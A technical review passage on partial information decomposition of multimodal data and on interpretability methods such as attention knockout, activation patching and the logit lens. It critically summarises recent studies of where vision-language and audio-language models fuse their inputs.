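The search over rearranged datasets is easy for two binary inputs but very hard for photos and sentences. Liang and colleagues built two estimators. The first, CVX, stores the probability of every combination of X₁, X₂ and Y in a table and finds the best rearrangement by convex optimisation. It is exact, but works only if each variable has at most about 100 values, so photos and sentences must first be sorted into clusters, which discards detail.

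The second, BATCH, handles continuous features, as long as the number of possible answers is finite:

1. Train one classifier per modality to predict the answer.
2. For a batch of examples, let a neural network assign a weight to every combination of one example's caption, another's photo and an answer.
3. Rescale the rows and columns of this table repeatedly until it agrees with the two classifiers.
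4. Adjust the network so that caption and photo together carry as little information as possible, and repeat with new batches.

Both estimators recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR. A harder test used ten synthetic datasets with 50-dimensional hidden vectors, some shared by both modalities and some private to one. The "true" values for these datasets are estimates, because the team calculated them from how it generated the labels and from the accuracy of the best model.

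| Planted information | True value | CVX | BATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Unique to the first modality | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Synergy only | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Both estimators found the right kind of information in these datasets, but only a quarter to a half of the true amount. In the synergy-only data, BATCH also reported 0.11 bits of redundancy where there should be none. In two mixed datasets with twice as much synergy as redundancy, it estimated about equal amounts of each. The estimates are therefore more reliable for identifying a dominant type of information than for measuring its amount or proportion.

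### Real datasets and human ratings

Liang and colleagues then applied CVX or BATCH to real datasets. For six of these datasets, three people each rated 50 examples for redundancy, uniqueness and synergy on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Dataset | Redundancy | Larger unique part | Synergy | Highest human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-MNIST (digits, image and sound) | 0.10 | 0.97 (image) | 0.08 | Unique to image |
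| VQA 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | Synergy |
| CLEVR (questions about images) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 | Synergy |
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | 0.26 | 0.49 (language) | 0.04 | Redundancy |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Unique to language |
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.30 | Unique to language |

VQA 2.0's high synergy is to be expected, since the dataset pairs each question with two photos and two answers. Liang and colleagues count four datasets on which the highest estimate and the highest human rating agree, but their table shows only three. For CMU-MOSEI, people gave language more weight than the other modality but rated redundancy even higher.

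Raters agreed well overall, with values around 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the humour and sarcasm datasets, however, their agreement was no better than chance for synergy and for what language alone conveys. A human check would have been most useful on these datasets, because it is already obvious that a question about a photo requires the photo.

The team also used PID to choose models for a new dataset. They estimated the dataset's four parts, found the synthetic dataset with the most similar proportions, and recommended the three types of model that had done best on it. On six real datasets, the recommended models reached 95 to 100 per cent of the best accuracy, but the ten candidates were often close in accuracy. On the redundancy-only data, the worst reached 67 per cent and the best 75, so even the worst choice would have achieved 89 per cent of the best result. A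 comparison with three randomly chosen models would have shown how much PID helped.

### From the data to the model

All of these numbers describe the data and don't depend on any trained network. To describe a model, we set Y to the model's prediction rather than the true label. Suppose a model for the XOR task always repeats the caption. The data still contain 1 bit of synergy, but the predictions contain 1 bit of information unique to the caption.

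Liang and colleagues measured redundancy, unique information and synergy in the predictions of ten types of model. The averages were 0.41, 0.37 and 0.21 bits, respectively. Synergy was 0.33 bits for tensor fusion and 0.09 for an additive model. The sum of the three quantities was consistently higher for predictions than for the true labels, probably because a classifier's inputs fully determine its prediction, while true labels also contain noise.

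They checked the values by removing a modality. The drop in performance correlated at 0.8 with the modality's unique information. Where unique information was close to zero, the drop correlated at 0.73 with synergy and at 0.01 with redundancy. This is good evidence that the three values measure what their names suggest, since losing a modality should do little harm if the other carries the same information.

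But PID on predictions still describes how inputs and outputs vary together, not how the model computes the outputs from the inputs. If the caption and the photo are copies of each other, a model that ignores the caption and a model that averages the two both get 1 bit of redundancy and no information unique to the photo. The gates of a gated unit were ambiguous for the same reason.

Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore had good reason to report two measurements in *InfMasking*, which evaluates a training method designed to increase synergy. They used PID to measure the information about the true label in each modality's encoding and InterSHAP to assess the trained predictor, and both measurements rose.

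### One example at a time

PID averages over a dataset, but detecting sarcasm may depend on synergy in one post and on the caption alone in another. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) splits the information for each example separately. For a single example, the information that an input x gives about the correct answer y is log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)], which is negative if x makes y look less likely.

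Negative values rule out the obvious definition of redundancy as the smaller of the two modalities' contributions. Yang and colleagues therefore write the information as a difference of two quantities that behave like ordinary amounts: h(x), how surprising the input is, and h(x|y), how surprising it is once the answer is known. They take the smaller value for each:

r = min[h(x₁), h(x₂)] − min[h(x₁|y), h(x₂|y)]

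The three equations then give the other parts. For AND with a caption of 0 and a photo of 1, the answer is 0. The caption gives 0.415 bits of information about the answer. The photo gives −0.585 bits because it makes an answer of 1 more likely. The formula yields 0.415 bits of redundancy, −1 bit unique to the photo and 1 bit of synergy. One could interpret this as the caption correcting a misleading photo.

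For AND, averaging the formula over all four pairs gives 0.561 bits of redundancy, −0.25 bits unique to each modality and 0.75 bits of synergy, compared with 0.311, 0 and 0.5 under Bertschinger's definition. OR is AND with all values flipped, so it should give the same results. Yet Yang and colleagues report about 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy for OR (converted from natural logarithms), close to Bertschinger's values, which they use as the correct answer. The noise they added to the inputs may explain this, because it can change which modality has the smaller surprise. Either way, the close match is not evidence that the two definitions agree.

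On a dataset of actions filmed with sound, the results per category are plausible. Playing the organ and playing the bagpipes had the most redundancy, while ripping paper and tickling had the most synergy. Shovelling snow had much information unique to the picture, and blowing one's nose had much unique to the sound. The method took 7 to 11 minutes per dataset, while BATCH took from 28 minutes to more than 16 hours. On UR-FUNNY, however, the method estimated four times as much synergy as BATCH (0.24 against 0.06).

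### Fusion weights set by PID

Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, built PID into the model itself, for tasks where the answer is a number such as a person's age. Their method, PIDReg, turns each modality into a vector, Z₁ and Z₂, and fuses them by a weighted sum that includes their entry-by-entry product:

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃(Z₁ ⊙ Z₂)

The weights come from the PID of these vectors and the answer. Synergy's share of the total becomes w₃, and each modality's unique share becomes that modality's weight. Redundant information could be credited to either modality, so during training a coin toss assigns it to one of them each time.

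Extra training losses make the calculation possible by pushing the vectors and the answer towards a joint Gaussian distribution, for which PID takes far less computation. They also push both vectors towards the same scale, which makes the weights less ambiguous than in other readable fusion rules.

Ma and Yu predicted age from two kinds of brain scan, using data on 1,642 people from 17 hospitals. Structural scans had 7.24 units of unique information and functional scans had none. Redundancy was 0.41 units and synergy was 0.14. The formula gives the structural scan 93 to 98 per cent of the weight, depending on the coin toss. The average error on hospitals left out of training was 6.29 years, compared with 8.70 and 9.46 for two rival methods.

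The weights are harder to interpret where redundancy dominates. For sound and text in CMU-MOSI, a collection of film reviews, redundancy made up 94 per cent of the total, so nearly all the weight switched between sound and text at random during training. This is defensible because the data don't determine which modality should get the credit, but a user learns little about what the model relied on. Interactions can also arise even when w₃ is zero, because a further network processes Z after the sum. If that network squares a number, for example, (z₁ + z₂)² contains the product 2z₁z₂.

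Some of the PID values are too high to hold for new data. For sound and video in CMU-MOSI, the total was 9.7 bits, which under the Gaussian assumption would allow almost perfect predictions. On test data, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.149 with the true ratings, which corresponds to about 0.02 bits. The encodings may have memorised the training examples, or the estimate may be wrong.

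### Large vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to the predictions of 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. BATCH needs a finite set of answers, so they used questions with fixed answer options. To get single-modality predictions, they replaced the image or text embeddings with random noise of the same mean and spread.

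Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. Synergy made up a larger share on MMBench (general visual questions) and POPE (whether an object is in the picture) than on PMC-VQA (medical images) and Reefknot (another test for invented content). Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between synergy and accuracy was 0.75 on MMBench, 0.74 on POPE, 0.43 on PMC-VQA and a non-significant 0.36 on Reefknot. On POPE, the correlation between total information and accuracy was only 0.16, so how a model's information is divided does seem to matter.

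As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. Synergy and accuracy loss should correlate to some extent by construction, because the synergy estimate already compares a model's predictions with and without a usable image.

They also retrained LLaVA-1.5. Synergy stayed negligible while they trained only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. It rose in the next stage, when they also trained the language model on instructions about images. They conclude that the model learns fusion in this second stage. However, when a model assigns too little probability to the answer options, the estimator replaces its answer with an even split over them, so a model that has not yet learned to pick an option would also show no synergy. Information unique to language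 was also low in the first stage, which fits this explanation.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *How Vision Becomes Language*. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, about 82 per cent of the information in the last layer was unique to language and very little was synergy. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams counted different things as "language". Xiu and colleagues used the question's embeddings before the model had processed them. Wu and colleagues used the question tokens' vectors at each layer, which by then had absorbed information from the image. If a question token in the last layer already stores the answer to an XOR task, the decomposition at that layer gives 1 bit unique to language, although the same answer is 1 bit of synergy between the original inputs. The 82 per cent is therefore compatible with heavy use of the image, and Wu and colleagues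 interpret it as visual information translated into language.

The amounts the paper reports are hard to believe. The four parts add up to 22 bits on average, enough to distinguish about five million equally likely answers. The abstract puts synergy below 2 per cent, but in the results for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 it averages 1.28 bits, or nearly 6 per cent. The paper describes the method as a stable proxy rather than an exact decomposition, and the trends across layers are probably more reliable than the totals.

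They also blocked attention between image and question tokens in LLaVA-1.6, predicting that information unique to vision, synergy and the total would all increase. All three increased in two of the six tasks. In a third task, attribute comparison, information unique to vision fell by 86 per cent.

### How much depends on the definition

Researchers have proposed several definitions of redundancy, which can give completely different results for the same data. Suppose the answer consists of two independent bits, one given by the caption and the other by the photo. Bertschinger's definition assigns 1 bit of unique information to each modality. Williams and Beer's original rule, which Wu and colleagues used, gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy because it compares only the amount of information each modality provides about the answer, without checking whether it is the same information.

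*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no definition of the decomposition can have all three of these properties: no term is negative; relabelling the data without losing information doesn't change the result; and the terms for a two-part answer equal those for its first part plus those for its second part once the first is known. The paper argues that impossibility proofs are useful because they direct effort towards combinations of properties that are achievable. In practice, synergy values are comparable only if they were computed with the same definition and estimator.

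Even the ranking of the parts can change between studies. On CMU-MOSEI, Liang and colleagues found mostly information unique to language and hardly any synergy, whereas Ma and Yu found synergy to be the largest part for all three pairs of modalities. The two teams used different encodings and different estimators, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

Estimates in high dimensions are improving, but they are hard to verify because nobody knows the correct values for real datasets. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) proposes an invertible network that maps each modality to a nearly Gaussian variable, which makes the search over rearranged data much easier. It reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods, but their accuracy depends on how well the mapping works.

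### A third modality

With three modalities, the decomposition breaks down because its parts can add up to more than the total information. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) recounts an example in which the three sources are two random bits and their XOR, and the answer consists of all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the total is 2 bits. Each bit is available from its own source or from the other two together, which makes 1 bit of redundancy between that source and the pair. These three parts add up to 3 bits.

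*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that no rule for leaving some parts out of the sum can correct this in general, by constructing two systems with identical parts but different totals. *Structural Impossibility* offers a remedy for the special case where the answer consists of the three sources themselves, which does not cover a classifier's output.

Researchers mostly analyse two modalities at a time, as Ma and Yu did with sound, text and video. This avoids the contradiction but can miss information entirely. For example, in the earlier task of telling whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, every pair of modalities carries 0 bits about the answer.

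## Tracing images and sound through language models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tried to find where in a vision-language model information from the photo combines with the question, which a decomposition into bits doesn't show. A model may have 32, 40 or 80 layers, and the two could combine in any of them. To find out where, researchers block attention from one token to another or overwrite an internal vector while the model runs, then measure how the answer changes.

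### Two sources of image tokens

LLaVA (2023) joins two pretrained networks, CLIP's image encoder and a language model. The encoder turns an image into one vector per patch, and a small network called the connector converts each vector to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these converted vectors as image tokens, followed by the question, and generates an answer. LLaVA's developers trained the connector first, then the connector and the language model together on questions and instructions about images.

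Chameleon (2024) is a single transformer trained from scratch on text and images, without starting from a pretrained language model or CLIP. Its image tokenizer replaces each small area of an image with an entry from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer replaces words with entries from a vocabulary. The transformer learns to predict the next token, whether text or image, so it can generate images as well as answer questions about them. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) call such models native multimodal models in *The Narrow Gate*.

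In both designs, the photo and the question enter the language model's first layer as one sequence. This is early fusion within the language model, even if LLaVA as a whole counts as intermediate fusion. Image and text can therefore mix from the first layer on, but training determines which layers mix them. The attention heads of the first ten layers may put almost no weight on the image, or they may copy image information that no later layer uses.

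Token order also matters because each token can draw only on earlier ones. The photo usually comes before the question, so the question's tokens can draw on the image tokens, but not the reverse. This leaves two routes for image information to reach the last token of the input, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. On the direct route, the last token draws on the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, it draws on question tokens that have already drawn on the image tokens.

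### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests a route by closing it. Researchers first used it in 2023 to study how text-only models recall facts. It works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its answer and the answer's probability.
2. Choose which tokens may no longer draw on which others, and in which layers.
3. In those layers, add minus infinity to the match scores of the chosen pairs before the softmax. Their attention weights become exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again.
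4. Run the model with this change and compare the answers.

Suppose the word "weather" has an attention weight of 0.5 on a patch of flood water, 0.3 on an earlier word and 0.2 on itself. Blocking the patch reduces its weight to 0 and raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes an implementation that applies the block in every head and keeps all states computed before it. Information from the patch that was added to the word's vector in earlier layers therefore stays there. A block that starts at layer 20 does no harm if the vector already contained all the necessary information from the patch by layer 10. Researchers can find out when a transfer is complete by varying the layer at which the block starts.

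### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies an inner state from one run into another. It needs two inputs with different answers:

1. In the clean run, give the model the original input, record the probability of the right answer and save the vectors at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, change the input so that the model loses the answer, for example by replacing the photo. Record the probability of the original answer again.
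3. In the patched run, give the model the corrupted input, but at one layer overwrite the vectors of some tokens with those from the clean run. The later layers continue from there.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

recovery rate = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run, the recovery rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Some studies copy activations in the other direction, from a run on a second image into a run on the first, and measure how far the answer moves towards the second image's answer.

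Recovery is always complete in two cases, so neither is evidence about how the model works. Overwriting all image tokens before the first layer is the same as swapping the photo, and overwriting the last token's vector after the final layer is the same as swapping the prediction. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the image tokens lose their influence and other tokens gain it.

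### The logit lens

To predict a word, a language model multiplies the last token's final vector by an output matrix E, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h from an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(E h_ℓ)

If the lens gives "wood" a probability of 50 per cent at layer 20 of 40, the answer is already readable halfway through the model. Researchers also apply the lens to image tokens to see which words the tokens resemble.

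The logit lens changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it reveals. A low probability from the lens doesn't show that the information is missing either, because earlier layers may store it in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compared the lens with small classifiers trained on each layer's vectors. On multiple-choice questions, the classifiers roughly matched the full model's accuracy by about layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 16 in InternVL2-8B. The lens became accurate only in later layers, after the models had converted the answer into the right letter.

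### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four models of the LLaVA family. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six types of GQA question, with about 920 examples of each, and kept only those the model answered correctly. For each layer, they applied the knockout across a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.36 counts as −60 per cent.

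| Blocked link | Where it mattered | Change in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question drawing on image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Question drawing on image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last token drawing on question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for choosing an attribute |
| Last token drawing on image | Nowhere for most types | Close to zero |
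| Last token drawing on itself | Nowhere | Close to zero |

On these questions, image information seems to travel through the question's tokens. To find out what information moves at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches did the most damage in the lowest layers, while blocking the object patches did the most around layer 10. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the image to the question's tokens, then details of the relevant objects.

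The evidence is stronger for the later stage than for the earlier one. The "other" patches usually cover most of the photo, so blocking them removes more of it, which could explain the large early drop. Around layer 10, however, blocking the smaller group had the larger effect. It is also unclear whether the early transfer is a general impression, because CLIP's encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a patch of sky may carry details about the dog beside it.

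The logit lens also showed that the probability of the lower-case answer, such as "wood", rose around the middle layers from almost zero to between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the question type. In later layers it fell, and the capitalised "Wood" took its place. The model had evidently computed the answer about halfway through and then capitalised it.

A formula in the paper swaps the two groups of tokens in the knockout. As written, it would stop image tokens from drawing on the question, which they can't do anyway because the question comes later. The text describes the intervention correctly, and the large effects show that the software blocked real links.

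### Describing a photo through the instruction's tokens

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers by giving InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, 80 photos with the instruction "describe the image". The instruction made up less than 5 per cent of the tokens but received over 60 per cent of the attention from the generated words. This is surprising because the instruction was the same for every photo.

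To compare descriptions, they had another language model list the objects in the original answer and in the answer under knockout. The F1 score falls both when objects disappear and when the altered model invents new ones. People agreed with 95 per cent of the listing model's decisions, but its lists varied slightly, so even a harmless knockout scored only about 0.8.

| Blocked link | Layers | F1 |
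| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated words drawing on image | All | 0.4 |
| Instruction drawing on image | All | 0 |
| Either or both | All except 20 to 40 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

When the generated words had no direct access to the image, the model still named the main objects. For example, it described an officer in sunglasses, but left out his smartphone and described his white cap as black. The information must have come through the instruction's tokens, the only route left. The last row shows that access to the image in a quarter of the layers is enough for nearly normal descriptions.

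The F1 score of zero is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. When the instruction was cut off from the image, the model repeatedly produced apologies for being unable to describe images, even though the generated words could still draw on every patch. Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the instruction's tokens hold a compressed version of the photo. But the tokens may also carry a much simpler signal, that there is an image to describe. Without that signal, the model may begin with a refusal and then continue refusing.

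A further experiment tested what the compressed version contains. The researchers let the model process a photo with "describe the image", kept only part of the result and asked new yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores about 50 per cent. With only the instruction's tokens, the model averaged 61.0 per cent accuracy. It scored 73.5 per cent on the type of scene but did no better than guessing on colours and counts (46.7 per cent each). Adding the 5 per cent of image tokens with the most attention raised the average to 81.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the intact model. The instruction's tokens evidently store the gist of a photo, while details stay in the image tokens until the model needs them to generate a word.

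### Early layers that the image can skip

Palacios and colleagues used a different intervention, layer skipping. They copied the image tokens unchanged past a range of layers and prevented the text from using them until after that range. They measured average performance on six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance without any image information.

When the image skipped the first six layers, LLaVA-1.5-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B all stayed above 0.9. Performance fell to the level of guessing only when the image skipped about half of the network. Skipping a moving window of five layers caused the largest losses around layer 8 in LLaVA, 16 in OneVision and 12 in InternVL2. For text, however, skipping even a few early layers brought language performance close to guessing.

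In OneVision, stopping the text from drawing on the image between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers for the image tokens did a lot of harm. The model apparently processes the image in these layers before the text uses it.

These results seem to contradict the 60 per cent drop that Zhang and colleagues found in layers 0 to 4. The windows may explain part of the difference, because a nine-layer window around layer 4 extends to layer 8, where LLaVA-1.5-7B is most sensitive. The measures also differ. The right answer's probability can drop by 60 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.36, without changing the accuracy if no other answer exceeds 0.3. The models differ in size too, and Zhang and colleagues found a weaker first stage in the 7B version of LLaVA.

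Song and colleagues, whose measurements of distracting attention appeared earlier, also set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In seven models, accuracy fell sharply when they did this in the early layers and fell little after about layer 18 to 20. They conclude that the early layers are the main site of fusion. But zeroing the tokens at layer 3 also deprives layers 4 to 20 of the image, so accuracy would fall even if layer 3 only passed the image along. The result is therefore compatible with those from layer skipping, which returns the image afterwards.

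The same reasoning casts doubt on their "review" layers. In LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, zeroing the image tokens at a late layer, such as layer 29, lowered accuracy again, although zeroing them a few layers earlier had not. The researchers compare this to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. But if the zeros carry over to later layers, zeroing at layer 25 would also remove the image at layer 29, so the late drop would have to come from the disturbance the zeros cause when they are inserted there. The researchers' interpretation holds only if each intervention affects a single layer and the image returns in the next.

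Palacios and colleagues also tested the middle layers by repeating LLaVA's instruction tuning while adjusting only layers 6 to 16 of the language model. This reached 98.9 per cent of the performance of full tuning and took 86 per cent as long, which supports their view that the middle layers are sufficient. But tuning all the other layers instead still reached 93.7 per cent. For OneVision, tuning the middle layers reached 100.4 per cent and tuning the others reached 98.0. The connection between image and text is therefore better trained in the middle layers, but it can evidently be trained in the others too.

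### Replacing a recording with silence

Models that answer questions about recordings use much the same design as LLaVA, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) applied activation patching to five of these models in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*. They asked the models to identify the animal, emotion, speaker's gender or language in a recording. Each prompt listed the possible answers and ended with the start of a reply, such as "The speaker's gender is".

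The clean run used the recording and the corrupted run used silence. In the patched run, the researchers gave the model silence but overwrote the vectors of all text tokens at one layer with those from the clean run. Before the first layer, the text vectors are the same in both runs, so recovery starts at 0. After the last layer, they include the vector that produces the prediction, so recovery ends at 1. The layers where recovery rises show where information from the recording enters the text vectors.

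| Model family | Where recovery rises |
| --- | --- |
| DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5 | Gradually, levelling off after layer 15 |
| Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio | Close to zero at first, then sharply within layers 18 to 31 |
| Voxtral | Earlier than in the others, most clearly for emotion and gender |

All five models receive sound and text in one sequence, but they fuse the two at very different depths. This is direct evidence that where the inputs are joined doesn't determine where the model fuses them.

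Chen and colleagues then patched one text token at a time. The last token gave the highest recovery in every model, which they describe as a bottleneck where the model retrieves the sound. In the deepest layers, this result is unavoidable, since the model computes the answer from that token. The smaller effects in the middle layers are more informative. For some attributes, patching the listed options, such as "male, female", also restored part of the answer, so these words held information from the recording before the last token did.

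The researchers consider silence a neutral baseline that preserves the length of the input and removes only the acoustic information. But a silent recording is a strange input for a question about a speaker, and a model might respond to the silence itself. The researchers also excluded every example that the model answered correctly with silence. If a model always outputs "male" for silent recordings, this excludes all recordings of men, and the gender results describe only women's voices.

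### One token as a gate

The native models that Serra and colleagues studied route image information differently from LLaVA. In these models, a special token marks the end of the image. It comes after all the image tokens and before the text, so it can draw on the whole image, and the text can draw on it. The researchers blocked the text's access to either this marker alone or all the image tokens but not the marker. Higher scores are better.

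| Model | Blocked for the text | VQA 2.0 | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
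| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

On ImageNet, Chameleon still performs well when its text tokens are blocked from every image token, as long as they can attend to the marker. When the marker is blocked, it fails almost completely. Captioning and question answering need more than the marker, presumably because one vector can't hold every detail. The effect is weaker in Emu3, another native model, than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts Emu3's drop in performance at roughly half across tasks, but on VQA 2.0 the drop is only 16 per cent, and blocking the image tokens did more harm there than blocking the marker.

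LLaVA's score of 0.00 on VQA 2.0 is suspiciously low. A model can guess many of that dataset's answers from the question alone, so LLaVA should still get some right if the knockout only hid the photo. The knockout must also have disrupted the language model, as it did in InternVL2, which produced endless apologies. LLaVA does depend on its image tokens, but missing visual information accounts for less of the loss than the table suggests.

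The researchers confirmed the marker's role by patching. They took photos of two kinds of animal, copied the marker's vector from one photo's run into the other's, and let the model complete "This animal is a". At the best layer, the prediction switched to the other animal in about 90 per cent of cases for Chameleon and 75 per cent for Emu3. Copying the marker had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

Attention weights alone would have identified the wrong token. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86 per cent of the text's attention to the image. Yet its vector contained almost no information about the type of animal, judging by whether photos with similar vectors showed the same class. The marker, which received less attention in those layers, did contain this information.

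Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the gate: training from scratch, learning to generate images, and an image tokenizer that records local detail rather than meaning. Generating images can't be enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U, which were built from pretrained language models, also generate images but have no gate. The researchers can't separate the other two causes because they studied only two native models, and both share all three features. Further training can also remove the gate. When the researchers hid the marker from the text during this training, the models learned to pass the information through other tokens, and their performance without the marker approached normal.

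### Routes that change with the question

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that one model can use both the direct and the text-mediated route. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of images with the same question but different answers. While the model processed one image, they replaced the question tokens' representations in every layer with those from its run on the other image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens another, so the prediction showed which set the model relied on.

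| Task | Images | Followed the question's tokens (%) | Followed the image tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an object | Coloured shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | Photos | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Position relative to another object | Coloured shapes | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| | Photos | 91.4 | 8.6 |
| Position in the image | Coloured shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | Photos | 89.9 | 10.1 |

The model names objects by the direct route and works out their relative positions through the question. The route it uses for an object's position in the image depends on the kind of image. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the model first has to find the object among distractors in a photo, but doesn't have to search when the image is a single shape on a plain background.

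The wording of the prompt also affects the path information takes. When the prompt listed the possible answers, information about the object began to travel through the text as well, although accuracy barely changed. This may help to explain the LLaVA results, because three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offer a choice, such as "wood or metal", while the one type with a slight direct flow from the image does not. The audio prompts also listed their options, and information from the recording accumulated at some of those words.

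Counting seems to use the direct route. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made 100 pairs of images of black dots, identical except that one had extra dots. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying the image tokens from one run to the other reliably changed the count up to about layer 15. The image tokens' influence then fell sharply, while the last token's influence rose and peaked at layer 23. Copying the question's tokens had almost no effect in any layer. In the logit lens, the right number entered the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first only at layers 27 and 28.

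The matched dots give a cleaner comparison than silence or a missing image, because both inputs are ordinary and only the number changes. But simpler images are less like those in real use. The switch between coloured shapes and photos shows that a route found with simple images may not be the one a model uses elsewhere.

### When a blocked route has a substitute

Salazar and colleagues also disrupted the direct route on tasks where the model normally uses it, and the model switched to the text-mediated route and kept its performance. A knockout that has no effect therefore doesn't show that the link was unused. Another route may have taken over, or the information may have passed through layers that the knockout left open. This weakens the conclusion that LLaVA's last token receives almost nothing directly from the image, since each test blocked only nine of the 40 layers. Similarly, the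 F1 of 0.4 for descriptions measures what InternVL2 can do through the instruction alone, which may be more than it normally does by that route.

The language model can make up for damage to the image encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention inside the encoder of LLaVA-13B, so that image patches could no longer exchange information, and tested how well object parts could be identified from the image tokens. In the undamaged model, this accuracy rose sharply twice across the language model's layers. When the researchers blocked attention in the last 6, 12, 18 and then all 24 encoder layers, both rises remained but moved to later layers of the language model, so where fusion happens there depends on the condition of the encoder.

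Patching avoids some of these problems because it leaves every route open, but its results depend on the choice of corruption. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using several kinds of altered instruction. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", but much less to an instruction that named an object missing from the scene. Someone who tested only one kind of change might therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the words matter.

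Wulff and Cangelosi also tested a popular shortcut. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient calculation, by multiplying each vector's change between the runs by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = (clean vector − corrupted vector) · gradient

The estimate assumes that the effect on the output grows in proportion to the size of the change. It closely matched the results of real patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so researchers have to check it for each model.

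The effect of an intervention can also depend on its strength, so testing only one strength can mislead. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza (2026) took the final vectors of Qwen3-VL-4B, just before the output matrix, and raised every entry below a threshold to that threshold. The model found about 6 percentage points more of the objects it had to locate with a threshold of 0, but 53 points fewer with a threshold of 1.

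Most of these studies are also limited to questions that the model answers correctly, because an intervention can't remove or restore a correct answer that the model never gives. In the open version of the position task, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on only 55.7 per cent of the photos. The reported routes describe how the model succeeds, and it may fail by a different route or by losing the information along the way.

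One safeguard is to apply all three tools to the same questions. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Gemma, using photos with added noise as the corrupted input. An answer that the logit lens can read in an inner state counts as repaired only if copying that state changes the model's output. The study could not include Qwen3.5 in the knockout comparison because most of that model's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention and so have no attention weights to block.

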